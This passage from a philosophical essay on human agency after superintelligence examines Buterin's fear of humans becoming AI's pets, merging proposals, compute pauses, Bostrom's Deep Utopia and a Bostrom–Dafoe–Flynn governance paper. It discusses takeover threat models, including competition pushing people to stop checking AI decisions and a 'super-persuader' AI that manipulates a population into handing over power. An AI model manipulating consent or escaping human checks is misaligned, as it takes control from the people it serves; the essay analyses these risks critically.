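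The example of the child assumes that the slave wants to be free. A machine with no such wish would have no reason to start the conversation, so the example applies only if alignment has at least partly failed. The argument from competition does not depend on alignment failing. Suppose every AI is perfectly obedient, and two generals are at war. The one who stops to check each of his AI's decisions will lose to the one who doesn't. Both generals know this and want to win, so both let their AIs decide. Economic incentives could have the same effect more slowly.

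Nielsen thinks Buterin's claim has a core of truth but applies more narrowly than it seems to. Chess is very competitive and computers play it vastly better than humans, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship. This is because the organisers forbid players to use computers, and spectators want to watch people. Armies have no organiser to disqualify them for using a better machine, but states could agree to limit what they hand over to machines. Buterin himself believes in such agreements. He credits the recovery of the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, and insists that it took deliberate effort. He should therefore conclude only that humans will lose command if they go on competing and cannot agree on limits.

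Nielsen also objects that people have already lost much of the agency Buterin wants to save, because forces much larger than any individual, such as big organisations, direct a lot of what people do. In his view, people who defend building advanced AI by asking what would happen if China got there first have already given up much of their agency to something larger than any human.

This weakens Buterin's argument less than it might appear to. The remark about China illustrates his point, since the speaker feels that competition has already left him no choice. Organisations today also still need people, who can refuse to cooperate. Buterin notes that people responsible for carrying out orders have prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open. A dictator whose soldiers were all robots would not have to worry about people refusing.

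### One AI or many

If competition takes control away from humans, one remedy is to end it by letting only one body develop advanced AI. Buterin discusses a proposal for a multinational consortium, which he expects would turn into a minimal world government. He also discusses a "pivotal act", in which an AI acts once to make the world safer and leaves humans in charge. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he suggested that the AI might build all the defensive technology humanity needs, burn every chip farm to give humanity a few more decades, and then disappear.

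Humans would be neither masters nor pets after such an act, so Buterin's argument does not cover this possibility. Nor does it cover Tegmark's gatekeeper, which is similar but stays on guard forever. Buterin's main objection is that people do not trust anyone with the power to build such a thing.

His evidence comes from nine small social media polls in which he asked whether people would rather delay AI by ten years for everyone or let a single group (a corporation, a government or a multinational body) monopolise it with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might therefore be more popular than a licensing scheme that favours a few developers.

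Buterin argues that the polls are informative despite their small size because the result was the same across different audiences and options. But Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they would probably oppose a central authority. If all nine polls attracted such people, their agreement adds little evidence. The polls also covered only human monopolists, and someone who would not trust a government or a company with superintelligence might still be happy for a kind AI to look after her.

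The opposite remedy is what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop their own AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. He understands the appeal, since most political theory favours a balance of power, but he doubts that the balance would hold, because many markets turn into monopolies without intervention. His doubts also come partly from running Ethereum, where more than 70% of the network once depended on a single program called Prysm. That share has fallen below 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

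In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained why AI might be even less stable. If every AI grows exponentially (dx/dt = kx), the ratios between them stay the same, so an AI that starts out twice as capable as another remains twice as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, an AI that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. For example, if each AI grows in proportion to the square of its capability (dx/dt = kx²), the same twofold leader's capability heads towards infinity at a time when the follower's has only doubled. No real machine could follow the second equation for long, but a small lead could become decisive well before the machine reached a physical limit. In Buterin's worst case, one developer finds a sudden improvement, such as a way to multiply its computing power by a hundred, and uses it to find all the other improvements first.

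Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Nielsen sides with Buterin here, because winners take all or most of the market in many information industries.

In Buterin's view, even a stable balance of power among AIs would not save humans from becoming pets. If the AIs act independently, they balance each other while humans only watch. If each AI works for a person, company or country, the owners are still competing, so they have the same reason as the generals to stop checking their machines' decisions. Having many AIs may protect people from a single tyrant, but it also preserves the competition that puts anyone who keeps humans in command at a disadvantage.

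Buterin concludes that life as a pet is an "attractor", a state that the world tends to move towards and then stay in. His discussion of human dictators helps explain why it would be hard to leave. Despots used to have to delegate and could not watch everyone, so their opponents could regroup far away, as in the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. If cameras are everywhere and AI interprets what they record, opponents may have nowhere to regroup, and an AI that ruled humans would have the same tools.

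A kind AI might give power back if people asked for it. But if it had rivals, the people who took power back would be at a disadvantage again. People's best hope of regaining power would be an AI that had no competitors and was willing to step down, and they would have to rely entirely on its goodwill.

### What is wrong with being a pet

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin describes the Culture, calls its humans pets and says he does not want to see such a world. He gives little argument that a comfortable life as a pet would be bad, and relies on the word "pet", which most readers will find humiliating. But anyone who thinks that only wellbeing matters can reasonably ask what a well-kept human would be missing.

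He comes closest to an answer at the end of the essay, where he calls humans "the brightest star". He is replying to people who think the Earth would be better off without humans, since they cheat, wage war and wipe out other species. He asks what they are comparing humans with. As far as anyone knows, only humans sometimes make an earnest effort to work out what is good and change their behaviour accordingly. Cats don't stop hunting mice for moral reasons, and the Sun, which will probably make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, can't consider the harm. If there is still life on Earth two billion years from now, he writes, human inventions will have saved it.

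This gives humans a reason to stay in charge apart from their own comfort, which is that the universe would be better off. But Buterin compares humans only with cats, the Sun and other things that already exist. A superintelligence might care about the good more consistently than humans do, as the Minds in the Culture arguably do. If it did, the same reasoning would favour putting it in charge.

One could also read the passage as a claim about what makes a human life valuable. If the best thing about people is that they try to do good, then people who can no longer affect anything important have lost the chance to do what they are best at, even if the AI does more good than they ever could. Buterin does not spell this out, and it would need more argument, because the Culture's citizens can still be kind to one another.

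Wiblin challenged Buterin on this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said he had enjoyed his childhood, when his parents made a safe place for him to play, although he did not really understand what they were doing. Going back to that might be a little embarrassing, but he could imagine adjusting to it and enjoying it. He asked why it would be so bad for people to play like children indefinitely while machines did the work.

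Buterin acknowledged that people differ a lot on this, but said that many clearly prefer a harsh life as a lion to a peaceful life as a sheep. His example was people who have made more than ten million dollars and do not retire. They could afford to surround themselves with a simulation that made them feel like kings, but they would rather go on doing bigger and better things. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life that no journalist would write about. Buterin agreed that it would be worth finding out what people think, and wondered how their feelings would change if they faced never having an impact again.

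People who become that rich are not typical, since somebody who prefers leisure will probably stop working long before she has ten million dollars. The rich who keep working also seem to want personal autonomy and practical contribution, through running their own projects and making a difference, rather than collective control. And if they would be frustrated as pets, then on a desire theory of wellbeing they would be worse off, so the example does not show that control matters apart from wellbeing. It suggests that comfort would not be enough for people driven to keep working, but Buterin has offered no reason to think the same of everyone else.

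Wiblin observed that the argument may still work if lions are a minority, because they will be the ones looking for an alternative. That explains why someone might pursue Buterin's programme, but it does not show that everyone else should take risks for it, especially if the lions could have a place of their own, like one of the sectors in Tegmark's dictator scenario.

Different levels of trust in authority may explain part of the disagreement. When he and Buterin discussed governments, Wiblin said he tended to trust authority because he grew up in a well-run country, Australia, with kind parents and a good school. Buterin answered that he was from "Mother Russia". People with Wiblin's experience may find it natural to imagine that whoever is in charge will look after them, but someone with Buterin's background will want to know what happens when that care stops.

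In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) defined more precisely the human agency he wants to preserve, dividing it into negative and positive freedom. Negative freedom means that other people, governments and superintelligent bots do not actively interfere with humans' ability to shape their own destinies. Positive freedom means that humans have the knowledge and resources to do so. The Culture does fairly well by this definition, because its citizens have enormous resources and the Minds mostly leave them alone. Buterin therefore has less reason to reject the Culture than he thought in 2023 if "their own destinies" means the course of each person's life, but his complaint still holds if the phrase means the destiny of humanity.

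### Merging as a way out

Buterin's general programme, d/acc, would not by itself prevent humans from becoming pets. He thinks defence and decentralisation go together because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler. His favourite example is Switzerland, which gives a lot of power to its provinces, decides major questions by referendum, and has survived partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

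Buterin thinks technology could protect other places as the mountains protected Switzerland. In *d/acc: one year later*, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters in buildings already slow the virus, and people carry pocket testers that beep if it is in the air. The disease dies out even though only about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected. He has similar hopes for secure computers and tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to Twitter posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

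These tools would help people defend themselves against criminals, states and perhaps the first dangerous AIs. But Buterin does not believe that humans "using tools with their hands" could hold their own against a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. He therefore proposes merging, so that the superintelligence includes the humans. The change would come in stages:

- **Collaborative tools.** Most AI image generators take one instruction and then do the rest. Buterin would prefer something closer to Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving the picture. When he makes an image for a specific purpose, he often needs about twenty rounds of erasing and redrawing.
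- **Closer interfaces.** Virtual reality, eye tracking and sensors that read electrical signals from the muscles would speed up communication with the computer. Brain-computer interfaces would then cut the time it takes for a signal to go back and forth from seconds to milliseconds.
- **Changes to the mind itself.** Biological enhancement could improve the brain directly. Eventually people might upload their minds to run on computers, and they could then protect themselves from physical harm by making backups.

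He summed up the idea in 2025 as building "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots in Japanese science fiction that a human pilot wears or drives. A suit does nothing until its wearer moves. Buterin thinks this would make AI safer too, because a human who gives feedback at every step can stop a plan that starts to go wrong. He also thinks it would give developers something to build, when AI safety advocates too often just tell them to stop.

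### Whether a merged human would keep up

Wiblin told Buterin that he thought merging with AI was a false hope. Engineers who wanted to get something from New York to London as fast as possible, he argued, would not build a plane around a bird and have the bird do some of the flying, because it would only slow the plane down. Similarly, a pure AI could think faster and redesign itself more easily than one attached to a human brain, which did not evolve to be part of a machine. The pressure that made people adopt AI would then push them to drop the human part. To prevent this, somebody would have to ban pure AI and permit only hybrids, which Wiblin thought would be very difficult.

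Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify. Success in the real world often depends on playing political games, and humans have evolved to handle deception and complicated social situations. He added that developers already base AI on humans by training it on enormous amounts of human-created text and video.

Neither reply is very convincing. An AI that has learned from human writing does not need to stay attached to a living human. Human social skills might be useful for a while, but Buterin gives no reason to think that machines could not surpass them too. He rejects the *Star Trek* future because he thinks civilisations that give humans a lesser role will win. By the same reasoning, hybrids that let the machine part decide will beat hybrids that wait for the human part. Merging avoids this problem only if the human part makes the whole system better, or if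 everyone agrees to keep it.

Buterin partly conceded this. He mentioned *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of uploaded humans. Uploads can copy themselves, and the ones that want to reproduce eventually dominate the population. Competition then uses up every spare resource, until the uploads work like factory hands in the early nineteenth century. Buterin fears that competition might even favour less and less conscious minds, because they would need fewer resources to run. He said that if he lived in such a world, his first instinct might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

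Merging may also come too late. Wiblin expected that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years of the interview, and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer. Buterin later wrote that the most compelling criticism he had received of d/acc as a whole was this same worry about time. In *d/acc: one year later*, he suggested making AI users, and perhaps the companies behind the AI, legally liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would need weekly permission from three international bodies, at least one of them without ties to the military. The permission would apply to all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

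Buterin says both measures are stopgaps. What runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The pause is also the kind of central control that d/acc is supposed to make unnecessary, although the three bodies could only stop the machines, not direct them.

### Who the merged human would be

Even if the technology works and arrives in time, it is unclear whether the result would be a human in control. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence is going to run the world, so the choice is between AI superintelligence and human superintelligence. But if the machine part of a hybrid does nearly all of the thinking, the biological part may be much like the eight-year-old. It might approve decisions it cannot follow and believe they are its own, which would be felt control at best.

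A further problem with uploading is that a scan of someone's brain might produce a program with her memories and personality while she is still sitting in the scanner. If the program is only a copy, she has gained no agency, even if the program has a great deal. Buterin does not address this because he assumes that people who have a backup are safe.

How serious these problems are depends on why human control mattered. If the aim is for someone who cares about the good to guide the future, a hybrid could do it, but so could a wholly artificial mind with the same concern, and nobody would need a brain implant. If the aim is for the people alive now to keep their say, it matters a great deal whether each of them survives the process as the same person. Nielsen is less attached to present-day humans. He expects several kinds of posthuman to emerge and thinks Buterin undervalues this variety,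 which "may make a brighter star".

Buterin also considers who would own the interface. He acknowledges that the technology would read from people's minds and write to them. A company that could do this could change what its customers wanted. He therefore wants a security-conscious open-source movement to take the lead, and asked Wiblin whether people would want Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload their minds.

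Nielsen doubts that open source would be enough. He could in principle rewrite his web browser, because its code is public, but in practice he is stuck with what he gets. Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to change such software, and fewer still have the time and money. He fears that the more technology people put into themselves, the more they will belong to its makers, however kind those makers are. Nielsen grants that it would help somewhat if a superintelligence could rewrite the browser for anyone who asked, but he thinks that just specifying what one wants takes great skill, as it does in directing a film.

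Some people would not merge, because they could not afford to or did not want to. Buterin admits that enhancement could give the powerful a further advantage, but he replies that some people already have access to ChatGPT and others do not, and that independent superintelligent AI would make the inequality worse. The comparison with ChatGPT is not reassuring, because someone without a chatbot can still vote, hold a job and understand what her government is doing. Someone who had declined to merge might understand as little of what the merged were doing as a dog understands of its owner's affairs, and she would then be the pet of other humans, or of what used to be humans. Merging would preserve collective control only if almost everybody took part, or if those who merged still had to answer to everyone else.

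Buterin has more recently turned to threats to human agency that do not require a superintelligence. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity, traces the term to a March post by Buterin. The Ethereum Foundation adopted it in a mandate ten days later.

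The three also talked about the danger of relying too much on automated systems and living on autopilot, and about why learning and thinking for oneself may become more important as AI improves. People can follow this advice now, without an implant, and it would help them keep their personal autonomy whoever runs the world. But a citizen of the Culture could also follow it without reducing the Minds' power.

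## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and activity that nobody needs

Buterin complained that humans in the Culture have nothing important to do unless a Mind gives them a job. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about a similar condition. He supposes that superintelligence has turned out well, an outcome Buterin doubts, and asks how people would then spend their days.

When *Deep Utopia* came out in March 2024, Bostrom asked readers of his website to suppose that humans develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well". He did not say who would govern it. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, he said the book sets aside the problems of alignment, how to stop people using AI for war and oppression, and how to treat machines that may have minds of their own. He thinks most effort should go into such problems, but that somebody should also ask what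 comes afterwards.

This assumption removes most of Buterin's reasons for wanting humans to stay in charge. Nobody in the solved world has to fear an AI that turns on them, a tyrant who owns one, or rivals who will win by letting AI make their decisions. But the assumption leaves open whether people collectively control that world, since either humans together or a kind AI might govern it well.

### From better government to a plastic world

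Bostrom approaches the solved world through a series of utopias. In the most familiar kind, people have better government or a better culture. Smith, in a Times of Israel blog post, mentions feminist and Marxist versions. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* that such societies still have scarcity, sickness and death, but handle them better.

A post-scarcity utopia has plenty for everyone. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockayne, where the feasting never stopped. Greenberg told Bostrom about a tribe that, if the story is true, imagines the afterlife as ordinary life with cows that give more milk. An earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), estimated that a modern version, giving every human $40,000 a year using 5% of world output, would require the economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about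 six times.

Abundance does not by itself end work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be four to eight times richer and would hardly need jobs. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people work perhaps 25% less than they did then and have used most of the gain to consume more, much of it to outdo one another. Economic growth cannot satisfy everyone who competes in this way. For example, two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht in the world, however much the economy grows.

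In a post-work utopia, machines also do the jobs. Billionaires may still want longer yachts, but they cannot earn them by working if AI does everything better and more cheaply. Bostrom allows a few exceptions where customers want a human to do the work. He suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians in an interview with the podcaster Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025). A politician who kept her post for that reason might have no power, since voters might want a human to present decisions that a machine had made.

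In the post-instrumental utopia, even household chores no longer need human effort. If the world is also "plastic", people can alter themselves as easily as their surroundings. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes people who change their bodies, emotions, abilities and desires with a thought or a pill.

Plasticity can quickly remove boredom, but Bostrom thinks a life can be boring even if the person living it never feels bored. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and carves hundreds of thousands of them.

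### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and, according to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, regards it as a relatively superficial problem. Society could develop a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life. This culture would have to replace more than wages, since work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation (Agatonović, 2025).

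Deep redundancy is harder to deal with because it also affects what people do in their free time. Many pastimes are partly practical. A man may jog both to enjoy the park and to keep his heart healthy, but he might not go out in the rain if tiny robots could condition his body while he slept. If a woman spent an afternoon shopping for a coat, an AI with a model of her taste would have chosen a better one. People might still jog and shop, but they would no longer have a practical reason to.

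Learning could lose its practical point in the same way, although Bostrom expects this to take longer. As he explained to Bi, a machine that taught someone a language by editing her brain would have to read a vast number of connections between her brain cells and work out what they already encode. It would then have to find and make changes that added the language without damaging her other knowledge or altering her personality too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so until then people will still have to study to learn things.

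Parenting is the most uncomfortable case. Davis describes an AI nanny that is always patient, enriches the child's life, and even has the right flaws. If a child is better off with this nanny, parents who insist on what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" are doing the child some harm.

Bostrom answered Bi that a relationship between two particular people has value that would be lost if one of them were replaced. Suppose a robot took a father's place and nobody noticed. The child might get better care, but she would be wrong about who was looking after her, and Bostrom thinks that alone could be bad. A hedonist would disagree if the child was just as happy. Even for those who agree with Bostrom, his answer works best for a father and daughter who already know each other. A newborn has little relationship with her parents yet, so they would need some other reason to refuse a robot nanny.

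Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts in shape. All humans so far have lived under these constraints. He wonders whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs" or find something else to give their lives structure.

### What people could still have

Bostrom starts with an empty slate and adds good things one at a time. He remarks that ending the suffering of people and animals might be reason enough to want such a world. The first good he then adds is pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting" but might be the most important single good. He suspects that many people who look down on it would change their minds if they could try the pleasures advanced technology could offer.

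Pleasure can also come with what Bostrom calls experience texture, meaning that the person enjoys something in particular, such as a beautiful view or a truth she has just understood. Alexander imagines utopians who have altered their brains to appreciate art far beyond Shakespeare. They might eventually run out of great art, but Bostrom points out that humbler pleasures don't fade with repetition. Someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as the one she drank a century earlier.

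Besides sitting and enjoying themselves, these people could take up autotelic activities, which are done for their own sake, such as dancing or playing the violin. Many such activities need a goal, and where people no longer have one, they can make one up, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. For example, nobody needs a golf ball to go into eighteen holes, and a golfer who did could carry it to each one. She has a reason to swing the club only because her goal is to get the ball into the holes *with a club*. Utopians could similarly adopt goals that rule out asking the AI for help.

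Alexander doubts that sport would survive. A weightlifter's success depends on his genes and his training. If scientists fully understood both, a computer could predict exactly how much he would lift in two years. The winner would be whichever of the few athletes with the best genes never missed a session. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one. Bostrom could reply that players can ban forecasts and upgrades, just as golfers ban carrying the ball. But Alexander thinks it would take a "Luddite surveillance state" to enforce such rules, and that people would struggle even to define an unfair advantage.

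Other purposes come from ties to people and traditions. A family that wants to keep up a ritual can't send robots to perform it, because then the family would no longer be keeping it up. Alexander's examples are going to church at Easter, fasting on Yom Kippur, and remembering a grandmother who hoped her descendants would think of her. Bostrom calls such reasons quiet values and compares them to stars, which are there during the day although the sun outshines them. War, poverty and illness now take up so much attention that people hardly notice quiet values. He thinks it would make sense to care more about these values once the emergencies are over.

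Some of these reasons depend on ignorance. Alexander worries that a superintelligence might work out which religion, if any, is true. Believers would then have to either give up their faith or go to church as a routine obligation. Bostrom touched on a possible answer when he told Bi that ignorance could become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later. This would suit a puzzle lover more than a believer, who wants her religion to be true and may find it hard to pray while refusing to look up whether it is.

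Ties to other people also last only as long as people want each other's company. A friend of Greenberg's said she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. Greenberg felt that conversation would lose much of its meaning if the other party had no inner experience. Bostrom replied that some AI companions might be conscious, and that people might stop wondering about it once they were used to them. He admitted that the idea seems repellent at first but wondered whether this was only the prejudice of an older generation. If later generations do prefer AI companions to people, the purposes that people now give one another will become rarer.

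### A climber who forbids her own rescue

Bostrom also mentions zones that exclude utopia's technology, where people could face real danger. Alexander liked this idea more than any other in the book, but complained that Bostrom did not develop it. Leech's imagined climber in the Culture, who orders a Mind not to catch her, illustrates what it would involve.

Suppose she wants to climb Everest. She could ask the AI to put her on the summit or to give her a body that can run up in half an hour. Neither would be mountaineering, any more than a helicopter ride is today, so she keeps her own body and takes boots, ropes and an ice axe. So far she is like the golfer. But she also thinks a climb without danger is not worth much, and she is in no danger while the AI watches over her. So before she sets out, she orders the AI not to help her, whatever happens and whatever she says.

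On the third day she falls into a crevasse, breaks a leg, and shouts that she has changed her mind. If the AI saves her, her order was never binding, and other climbers will know that they aren't in real danger either. If the AI obeys the order, she will die begging for help that could have reached her at once. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but she could then die only if she was unable or unwilling to say it, which restores most of the safety she wanted to give up. He leaves open whether the law should allow zones with no safe word.

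She has a lot of personal autonomy, since she chose the goal, the equipment and the risk. Her effort also has a practical use. Nobody needs her to reach the summit, but her survival depends on how well she climbs, and her life matters. So people in Bostrom's world could do something that makes a real difference, though only because the AI has agreed not to intervene. The medical researcher under Tegmark's protector god is in a similar position, although nobody asked him whether he wanted to be.

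The climber cannot guarantee by herself that the AI will obey an order to stand back. Someone has to decide whether such an order is binding, whether a nineteen-year-old may give one, and whether a climber's children have any say. If humans make these rules together and can change them, they have collective control over at least these decisions. If the AI makes the rules, she is free to risk her life only for as long as it allows her to. Alexander observes that questions like these would keep politics going in utopia, and he is surprised that Bostrom says so little about politics as a source of meaning.

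### Purposes made to order

A golfer or a climber may still feel that she made up her goal. Bostrom suggests getting a purpose from someone else. If Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wishes that Anna would do something herself, she can satisfy him only by doing it. In Alexander's version, Ben promises to be sad unless Anna climbs Everest, and alters his own brain to keep the promise if he has to. Anna then has to climb to save him from misery. Ben also gains a purpose by giving her one.

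Alexander finds this gimmicky. It also fits badly with a plastic world, where Anna could save herself the climb by persuading Ben to change his brain back. Bostrom could fairly answer that she cares about the wishes Ben actually has and wouldn't try to talk him out of them. But then her purpose lasts only while both of them refuse an easy way out.

Ordinary requests are more convincing than ones invented to keep someone busy. Greenberg gave the example of a wedding speech. If the speaker let an AI write it, the couple might be disappointed however good it was, because they wanted him to put some thought into it.

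A purpose designed for people may give them agency or only imitate it, depending partly on whether they can fail. A golfer uses real skill, makes real choices and sometimes loses. But Hammerton mentions that AI could design tasks to use people's enhanced abilities, and an AI that knew a player well enough could make every task just easy enough for her to succeed. Like the young man whose father secretly arranged his jobs, she would feel in control, but her pride in her success would rest on a mistake.

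It also matters why the other person wants the thing done. A small child who helps to make supper may be delighted until she realises that it would have been ready sooner without her. If Anna found out that Ben adopted his wish only to give her something to do, she might be disappointed too. She might also be touched that he went to the trouble. People differ on this, so Bostrom's proposal will work better for some than for others.

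None of these purposes gives people a say in the course of their civilisation. People could be fully occupied playing golf, climbing mountains and giving wedding speeches while someone else made all the decisions that affected them collectively.

### Whether such lives would be meaningful

Hammerton explains that Bostrom tests his utopia against a theory by Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. On this theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Utopians whose effort is redundant could not do this. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, which should be easier in utopia than now. He then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which does not require anyone to produce anything good.

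Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals, so a reader who shares Metz's view has little reason to adopt it. Bostrom also suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but does not say how much of them it would take. Without knowing this, Hammerton argues, nobody can tell whether the trade is a good one. He supposes Bostrom would reply that he did not set out to write a technical work on value. That reply excuses the omission, but the book still gives no argument against the view that a comfortable life without any contribution is a bad trade.

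Bostrom thinks the subject is worth studying now because humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, though some readers will think it can wait. He adds that extreme cases let philosophers study the elements of human values separately, as a particle accelerator does with matter. Hammerton thinks both points are excellent but regrets that Bostrom never returns to them and that the book has no proper conclusion. A dean cuts the speaker off in the last lecture before he can reveal the meaning of life.

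Alexander wanted a story set in utopia. The book contains plenty of fiction, but as far as he can tell none of it takes place there, and he is not sure he could write such a story himself. Bostrom can reply that he never meant to sell utopia to anyone. He also told Clearer Thinking that people's goals are tied to their present circumstances, so a very different life seems like somebody else's. This may explain why such a story is hard to write, but it also gives people less reason to want utopia for themselves, if the person who would enjoy it hardly seems to be them.

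Davis also calls it a fantasy that humans would rule a solved universe with the bodies and desires they evolved on the African savanna. She argues that they would want to change, and that most inhabitants would be new kinds of beings, about whom Bostrom says almost nothing. Bostrom largely agrees that people would change. He told Greenberg that it would be a bit of a letdown if humans stayed in their present form and kept doing the same things for millions of years. If people can become something else, it matters a great deal who decides what they become.

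### The space heater that inherited a fortune

One of the stories in *Deep Utopia* deals with this question. The richest man in the world dies and leaves everything to a foundation for the benefit of ThermoRex, his cheap space heater. He explains that the heater had made his life better, while the people around him were backbiting and ungracious. His trustees now have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on an object that doesn't want anything.

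The trustees decide to connect the heater, ThermoRex, to an AI. ThermoRex learns to speak, becomes an international celebrity, and eventually grows superintelligent and perhaps divine. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked them early on to disconnect the AI and let it stay a heater.

The trustees resemble a benevolent AI that looks after humans. They have almost unlimited means and a duty to do what is good for somebody else, and they have to work out what that is. At first the heater has no wishes to guide them. Once it can express a wish, it is a mind the trustees made, and they could presumably have made one that wanted to continue. Granting its request may destroy a person who has only just come into existence, while refusing means improving that person against her will for her own good.

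A desire theory of wellbeing favours granting ThermoRex's request, unless the theory counts only what ThermoRex would want if it were fully informed. It might have to become much cleverer to be fully informed, and by then it would probably be glad that the trustees had refused. The case of the monk who never left his monastery raises a similar difficulty, but the trustees can change what ThermoRex wants as well as what it knows, so its later gratitude is poor evidence that they did the right thing.

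Humans, unlike a heater, already have wishes and can refuse an improvement before anyone has altered their minds. This gives them a better claim than ThermoRex to have their refusal respected. The trustees also differ from most pet owners in making ThermoRex far more powerful than themselves. Buterin also wants humans to become more powerful, by merging with AI, but he wants them to direct the change themselves.

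### Who governs the solved world

Bostrom does not specify who governs his utopia, so readers have had to make their own assumptions. Greenberg proposed to assume that AI was still under human control "to a reasonable degree", and Bostrom did not object. Alexander suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might run it. Bostrom's account of pleasure, golf and tradition does not depend on which of them is right.

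When Greenberg asked about global coordination, Bostrom described a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. He thought the arrival of advanced AI was perhaps the most likely way to get one, either because one actor became strong enough to impose itself or because AI made it easier to cooperate. He has also written about a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear, similar to the bracelets in Tegmark's dictator scenario. He deliberately gave it an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". He instinctively sides with individuals against the state, but he can imagine a good version of such surveillance, like a village where everybody knows who cheats, and he says he doesn't know which would make the future go best.

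He says more about how humanity should reach such a world in the paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who worked with him at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom and colleagues do not argue for one political ideal. They ask which features of government would become more important than they are today, whatever a person's politics. Their requirements for the process are:

- **Wisdom and understanding.** Those in charge should think from first principles, understand the technology, and reliably get the most important things roughly right. They should also be able to admit a fundamental mistake and change course.
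- **Speed.** They should be able to act quickly and worldwide, or else slow AI down enough for ordinary politics to keep up.
- **Adaptability.** They should be able to revise laws and principles that no longer fit.

A small committee could meet all of these requirements, and the paper states that the agency in charge may be individual or collective. The ability to change course is valuable, but it belongs to whoever governs, and the people they govern might have no way to make them use it.

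The paper does argue that everyone should benefit. Its example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk that it will destroy humanity. The paper argues that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the gains. This would compensate her for a risk that others chose to take, but it would not give her a vote on whether to take it.

They also want individuals to keep a decent amount of power over their own lives. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of power over one life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The preference is a reason to spread power widely, since both options give the same power on average. It supports personal autonomy more clearly than collective control.

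The authors consider how much of politics people might leave to AI. Citizens take part today because they know things their rulers don't, because their interests might otherwise be ignored, and perhaps because taking part is good in itself. A superintelligence could weaken the first two reasons by gathering all the relevant knowledge without asking anyone and learning people's preferences well enough to predict how they will change. Participation might still have intrinsic value, or people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to interfere in politics once it was clear that they only made things worse for themselves and everyone else.

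Bostrom and his co-authors present this as a possibility and do not recommend it. Bostrom also does not seem to want machines to settle the largest question, which is what people want from the future. He told Greenberg that somebody will eventually have to decide this, perhaps a few people in an AI laboratory, a government, or all of humanity together. He hopes whoever decides will read his book first and approach the decision in a generous, playful and open-minded way, but he does not insist that everyone take part.

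Even a vote that included everyone could cause problems if digital minds had the same rights as humans, because a mind that can copy itself can multiply its votes. The authors see three options, none attractive: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let those who can pay for the most copies win. One way to deny equal votes would be to make copies share the original's vote, so that creating more copies would not increase their total.

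A more basic problem is whether people's agreement would still mean anything. The paper describes a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If it persuaded a whole population to hand over power, the handover would look like a free collective choice, though the AI had in effect made it. The paper suggests that consent might count only if the person had an AI adviser of her own, or if an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. Society already protects children in a similar way. But the guardian could also veto good deals, and the humans it protects may be unable to tell them from bad ones.

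## Amodei's Machines of Loving Grace and who directs the AI

Bostrom left open who would govern a world in which AI had gone well. Amodei writes about the first decade of powerful AI, when people would have to settle that question. He took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", leaving out "All Watched Over by", the words that would worry Buterin most. He has since published four more essays on the subject, the latest in November 2026, and in them he worries much more about who will control AI.

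### Geniuses who work for somebody

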